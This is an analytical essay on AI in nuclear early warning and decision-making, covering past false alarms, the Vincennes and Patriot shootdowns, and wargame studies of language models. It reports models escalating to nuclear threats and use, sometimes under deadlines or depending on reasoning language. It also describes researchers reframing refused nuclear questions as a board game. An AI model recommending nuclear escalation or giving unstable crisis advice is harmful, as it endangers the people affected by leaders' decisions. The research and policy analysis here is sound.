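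The historical alarms support this argument only in part. Of the three, only the 1983 alarm came from software misreading sensor data, the kind of mistake that machine learning might prevent or repeat. The 1979 and 1980 errors arose in computers further along the warning system, so a better detector would not have prevented either. Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine, but Podvig has corrected this version of the story.

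The argument about training data is stronger. Horowitz points out that there is no large set of real nuclear attacks to learn from, so developers would have to use simulated ones. This matters more for recognising an attack, and for knowing how often the software will be wrong, than for recognising a single launch, because countries regularly test missiles and launch satellites. To show with 95% confidence that a system gives less than one false alarm a decade, engineers would need to run it for about 30 years without a false alarm. Replaying old recordings would help, but only as long as the sensors and what they detect stay much the same.

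AI could also weaken the check of satellite data against radar, which depends on the two systems failing independently. If one model interprets both feeds, a single flaw can make both show an attack that isn't happening. Boulanin and colleagues recommend using different algorithms for different sensors, and the Russian expert's argument suggests using different training data as well. Even then, two teams that train on similar simulations may build in the same wrong assumption about what an attack looks like.

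AI can also introduce mistakes through the advice it gives. Geist and Lohn thought it was reasonable to expect that by 2040 AI could advise leaders on some aspects of escalation and play parts of military wargames better than people. They mentioned the computer game StarCraft as a step on the way, and a DeepMind system reached the game's top league in 2019, the year after their study came out. General-purpose language models can now discuss a crisis and propose options in plain English, so AI advisers have arrived well before 2040. It is unclear whether their advice is good. Geist and Lohn expected the riskiest period to come just after a new ability appeared, before its users had learned its limits, and AI advice is now in that period.

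It is hard to establish how far nuclear forces already use AI. For *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Saalman (2026) had to rely heavily on technical journals, media and industry reports. She describes AI in China's radars and early-warning platforms, and reports that US national laboratories use OpenAI's models. This is evidence that AI is reaching nuclear institutions, but using it to manage a stockpile is very different from using it to judge an incoming attack.

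### Could AI give leaders more time?

The main objection to this argument is that automated warning was meant to give leaders more time. Boulanin and colleagues write that the United States and the Soviet Union automated detection so that leaders would get radar information sooner and have longer to decide. Horowitz thinks AI could do this again by recognising a launch faster, which would allow more careful thought. Some Chinese experts are hopeful as well. Saalman cites a 2018 Tsinghua University report which argued that better reconnaissance could help rivals who don't trust each other to judge each other's intentions. The report also suggested that a country worried about its silos could strengthen them.

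Better detection would help most in an attack from submarines, which might leave a president five minutes to decide after five minutes of detection and assessment. If software cut detection and assessment to one minute, the president would have nine. In an attack from land, the longest delay is the wait for radar confirmation, which AI can't shorten because the missile must first rise above the radar's horizon. An opponent with the same technology may also use it to fight faster. Boulanin and colleagues call this a paradox, because systems that commanders adopt to cope with a lack of time can leave them with even less.

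More reliable warning would be valuable even if it saved no time. The risk of a mistaken launch depends on how often false alarms happen and how likely people are to act on one. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, the risk would fall unless people also became at least ten times as likely to act on each. That could happen, because officers have caught every serious false alarm so far, which suggests the chance of their acting on one is probably low. If it is one in 1,000, for example, it could rise by much more than a factor of ten. For the hypothetical sensor in the previous section, on a day when the chance of an attack is one in 100, making false alarms ten times rarer would raise the probability that an alarm is real from 91% to 99%, so an officer who doubted it would usually be wrong.

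A more general reason for optimism, according to Horowitz, is that armed forces want their weapons to work and leaders want to keep control of them. A state confident of its second-strike capability has little to gain from risky uses of AI, and he thinks this may explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear functions. He also expects trust in AI to change, because people trust a new technology too much at first, too little after it disappoints them, and eventually about as much as it deserves. The early period is the most dangerous, but too little trust can also do harm if officers ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm.

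This is a good argument about the United States, but it is less reassuring about states that doubt their second strike. Horowitz himself names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as more likely to be tempted by automation. He adds that autocrats may like software because it can't disobey an order, and they might want to remove an officer in Petrov's position for the same reason. Confidence can also change. If AI tracking made Russia or China doubt that its forces would survive a first strike, it could become tempted too, and a mistaken launch by an insecure state would hit a confident one. Horowitz says there isn't yet enough evidence to settle any of this. In 2024 Scharre and Michael Depp argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks, an argument they revisited in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026).

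### Where the comparison with launch on warning breaks down

Launch on warning is a single decision with a deadline set by the flight time of the incoming missiles. Nobody can extend that deadline or recall a ballistic missile after launch. Most of the fighting that AI would speed up consists of many smaller acts, such as moving a drone, jamming a radar or shelling a position. Some of these acts kill people and can't be undone, but a commander who sees something going wrong can usually stop before the next one.

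Incidents with uncrewed vehicles can unfold slowly. In December 2016 China seized an American underwater drone and returned it about a week later. Boulanin and colleagues say this did little harm to relations, and that the seizure of a crewed submarine would have been far more serious. They also note that India and Pakistan bombed each other's territory in February 2019, reportedly without changing the alert status of their nuclear weapons.

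Commanders also choose the pace of most operations, though not entirely freely. If one side's drones react in seconds, an opponent who waits for a person to approve every shot will lose equipment and perhaps the battle. But those losses build up gradually, and a commander can limit them by spreading forces out or keeping some in reserve. By contrast, a country that keeps most of its missiles in silos could lose most of them in a few minutes. A ship under missile attack is much closer to the silo case because the incoming missile's flight time sets the deadline, but a captain who responds to a false alarm usually only wastes an interceptor.

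The pressure to use weapons before losing them does carry over, since it applies to aircraft on a runway or a missile battery the enemy has just located as well as to silos. So does the dependence on sensors. In both settings, people act on what a screen shows them, and bad data can mislead many of them at once, as happened in 1979. AI could spread such mistakes further, because thousands of weapons may run the same software and misjudge a situation in the same way.

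The comparison is closest when conventional weapons hit what a nuclear power needs to retaliate. Early-warning radars, communications satellites and mobile launchers can be useful targets in a conventional war, and AI would help find and strike them faster. A commander might approve these attacks one at a time, each for a good military reason. The opposing government would see its ability to detect an attack and retaliate shrinking by the hour, and might decide to launch on the next warning it received.

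## Evidence from automated weapons, experiments and language model wargames

Air defence crews have faced a smaller version of the launch-on-warning problem for decades. A computer helps them identify what is approaching, and they have minutes or seconds to decide whether to fire. Official inquiries have reconstructed some of their worst mistakes in detail. Evidence on newer kinds of AI comes mostly from simulated crises in which language models make the choices.

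### The Vincennes and a radar that was right

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) concluded that Aegis, the ship's network of radars and computers, had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. According to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, Navy leaders had feared that the inquiry would condemn Aegis.

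The misidentification began when an operator picked up a military identification code and announced that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. The code probably came from another plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The operator had pointed his equipment at the airfield, and it did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but the air defence team kept treating it as a fighter.

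As the aircraft came closer, a crewman repeatedly reported that it was descending towards the ship. His own screen would have shown it climbing steadily. The ship's senior air defence officer had the same reading in front of him but passed the report to the captain without checking it. He later explained that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable, not to the data. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure what is happening reject information that doesn't fit.

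The crew had seven minutes and five seconds between detecting the airliner and deciding to fire. Captain Will Rogers, who was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, learned of the aircraft about four minutes before the decision. He held fire when it was 20 miles away because the ship's electronic sensors had not confirmed the threat. The regional commander, General George Crist, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, and thought the false report that the plane was descending might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the report was pivotal, because the aircraft was flying straight at the ship and had not answered warnings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe himself had first told the public that the plane was diving.

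The Vincennes crew would have done better to trust the machine's altitude reading over their colleague's, so the case was closer to the reverse of automation bias, though people sometimes cite it as an example. Design still played a part. The equipment made it easy to attach the wrong code to a target, and the large shared display could not show altitude. Crowe recommended adding an indicator to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which supports the optimists' case that better software could help a hurried crew. But he also noted that no machine could have given the captain more time so close to the airfield.

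### Patriot and a label that was wrong

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air and missile defence system misclassified a British Tornado jet as a missile, and its operators shot the jet down, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence found that the symbol on the operators' screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification request, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the Tornado's identification equipment had failed. He also blamed the broad criteria that Patriot's software used to classify anti-radiation missiles, and rules of engagement that gave friendly aircraft too little protection.

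Another Patriot battery shot down an American fighter after the system classified it as a ballistic missile. Three aircrew died in the two incidents, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Its task force found that Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned in training to trust the software. Automatic operation suits a heavy missile attack, when operators have no time to examine each target. But in Iraq the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

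The software could therefore have done great damage even if it was very rarely wrong. If each of 60 batteries had observed every sortie, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, and two fatal errors would be a rate of less than one in a million. The true number of chances was smaller. But two of the eleven targets were friendly aircraft, and that 18% rate led the Army to commission a study of human performance by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. Mistakes made up such a large share because real targets were rare, as they are for nuclear warning systems.

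Patriot is a clearer example of trusting a machine too much, although the crews had few alternatives. NORAD's officers in 1979 could compare the main display with direct sensor feeds, but the Defense Science Board found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with weak links even to its own headquarters. The soldiers who killed the Tornado's crew had a symbol on a screen and an unanswered identification request, and thought they were about to be hit. They were in the loop in the sense that they made the decision to launch.

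A psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s wrote for CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, that its semi-automatic mode keeps the operator closely involved, while its automatic mode was a much bigger departure from earlier systems. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that an Army briefing after the war recommended running the batteries manually. The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control. That would protect friendly aircraft, but in a large missile attack it could also take away the seconds a battery needs to defend itself.

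### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Patriot's software classified objects, but a language model can also recommend how to respond to them, so researchers have begun to test such models by having them make decisions for countries in wargames. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two early studies from 2024. In wargames among invented nations, Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China game without nuclear options. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

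In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 longer games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, with each model leading a nuclear superpower. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The models saw only descriptions of the possible actions, and Payne scored the actions afterwards on a scale that ran up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Using a tactical nuclear weapon scored 450, and threatening a strategic strike scored 850.

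Nine games had no stated deadline and twelve did. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained, with a median peak of 175, and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, its median peak was 900, it used at least tactical nuclear weapons in every game, and it won six out of eight. The fear that time pressure causes escalation therefore seems strongly supported for GPT-5.2, but the effect was not general. Claude's median peak stayed at about 850 with or without a deadline.

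The results also have other possible explanations. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios instead of playing the same scenario with and without one, so the stories may account for some of the difference. The deadlines were counted in turns, so a model went through the same steps on its last turn as on its first and was under no pressure to think faster. On the last turn, a losing player had no later chance to recover, which differs from the time pressure on a president with five minutes to decide.

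Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, to simulate accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign (725) in the other. Both choices are alarming, but neither was a decision to destroy the other country. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. No model made even a small concession in any game, and models that backed off only reduced their level of violence.

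### The same question, asked five times

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked models separate questions instead of running a long game, so that they could collect many more answers. Their benchmark, published in August 2026, has 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models advised a real nuclear state and chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the state and the wording, shuffled the options and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

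The share of escalation answers in which a model chose a nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE, from China's Baidu, to 23% for GLM, also Chinese. Nearly all of these choices were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. Averaged across models, the rate was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

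The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not see this variation. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, a single query has an 80% chance of missing it, and five queries will all miss it about a third of the time. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation prompts, but it also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency alone is not reassuring.

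The language a model reasons in can affect whether it launches a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Touchent then kept the prompt in English but told Claude which language to reason in. Claude launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. Telling it to write out its analysis in English had therefore more than doubled the original 40% rate. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

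### What the games can show about advice to leaders

These studies are good evidence that a language model's advice in a crisis can change for reasons unrelated to the crisis, which is a serious defect in an adviser. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI would make war more likely, because no person received the advice and decided whether to follow it. The Patriot crews accepted a wrong label when they had little to check it against, while the Vincennes crew ignored a correct reading. A president could likewise follow a machine's recommendation or reject it.

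The experimental setup may also encourage aggression. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game. Touchent also told the model that its leaders expected it to win. Jensen and colleagues left out options such as private talks or a request for more information. In a check on a small sample of the escalation questions, models that were allowed to reject all the listed options did so 19% of the time.

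There is little evidence for the common claim that AI is more trigger-happy than people. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, made the claim on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, and his former colleague Pranay Vaddi replied that it depends on what a game is meant to test. Payne's study had no human players, Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, and the 2024 study that did include experts offered no nuclear options. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also released newer models since these tests, so the percentages come from models that a government would probably no longer choose. Any successor is worth testing for the same instability, and none of the studies has yet tested a model with a real time limit.

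### Would an automated threat work?

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States build an automated retaliation system, its own "Dead Hand", a reference to the Soviet Perimeter system. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave a president so little time that an enemy might hope to destroy the command system before anyone could order retaliation, and that an automated response would remove that hope. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that such a system is meant to be defensive, but a state could also use one to get away with aggression.

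In theory, a threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. Handing the decision to a computer should make the threat more credible, because a computer has no fear of death. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this in Britain with a fictional scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens nuclear strikes on Europe if NATO attacks his forces there. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch, while in the other, AI would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or approaching strike aircraft.

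| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked | Support for attacking anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Lower with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No statistically clear difference |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | About 39% either way | About 9 percentage points lower with automation |

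The results support the theory only in part. The public found the automated threat more believable, but in the larger sample this did not clearly make people back down. The politicians were more willing to back down, but not because they thought a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. In the first study, 20% of the public strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary one, so most people did not change their minds.

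The experiment's design also favored automation. Researchers told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, which a real government would struggle to prove to its enemies. The experiment tested a threat made during an invasion, whereas Lowther and McGiffin's claim is about deterring a surprise nuclear attack. An ordinary threat to retaliate is already much easier to believe in that case, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether their proposal would add to deterrence.

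The imagined Russian system is also more dangerous than Perimeter, which waited for nuclear explosions. The imagined system would launch on warning with nobody to question the warning, so under it the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 could each have started a war. In the first study, the public put the chance of an accidental launch more than 13 points higher with automation. The politicians saw no significant difference, which is worrying because people like them would decide whether to build such a system. McGuire argues that the United States has little to gain from automation because it trusts its officers to carry out an order and has planned extensively for the loss of its leaders.

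### What the promises of human control cover

Most nuclear states have said they won't go that far. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments the same year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, described this as a shared intention that both governments expressed in the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting, but said he wouldn't call it an agreement.

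Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear states, all except Israel and North Korea, as having made some such commitment. The number depends on how strictly a commitment is defined, since it includes Russia, which Schwartz and Horowitz say has made no such pledge.

The promises rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. They mostly leave open how AI may shape the information a leader receives beforehand. The American wording goes furthest because it mentions "informing" the decision, but an officer reading out a computer's assessment could arguably satisfy it. McGuire, who pushed for a commitment while working at the White House, says that "no AI" in nuclear command and control was never the aim. He expects AI to be very useful in early warning and wants to reserve only the decision to use the weapons for the president. Congress has similarly encouraged AI that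 combines sensor data and supports decisions, while requiring human action to carry out a nuclear order.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have met a requirement for human control. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) argues more generally that the meaning of human control is unclear if leaders rely on assessments written by AI, or have so little time that they must. It proposes that every nuclear state conduct "fail-safe reviews", regular independent examinations of how its nuclear systems might lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use, and extend them to AI. Reviewers would have to find out where AI is already in use and stop assuming that engineers can test it as thoroughly as older equipment.

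McGuire has also suggested a limit that would be easier to state, a ban on fully autonomous vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons. The ban would not address the problem of bad advice. Reviewers could address it by checking whether an officer has a source of information that doesn't pass through the same software, and whether a model gives the same answer twice. But a government also has to act on what reviewers find. Patriot's identification equipment had performed badly in many exercises before 2003, and the Defense Science Board said it was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it.
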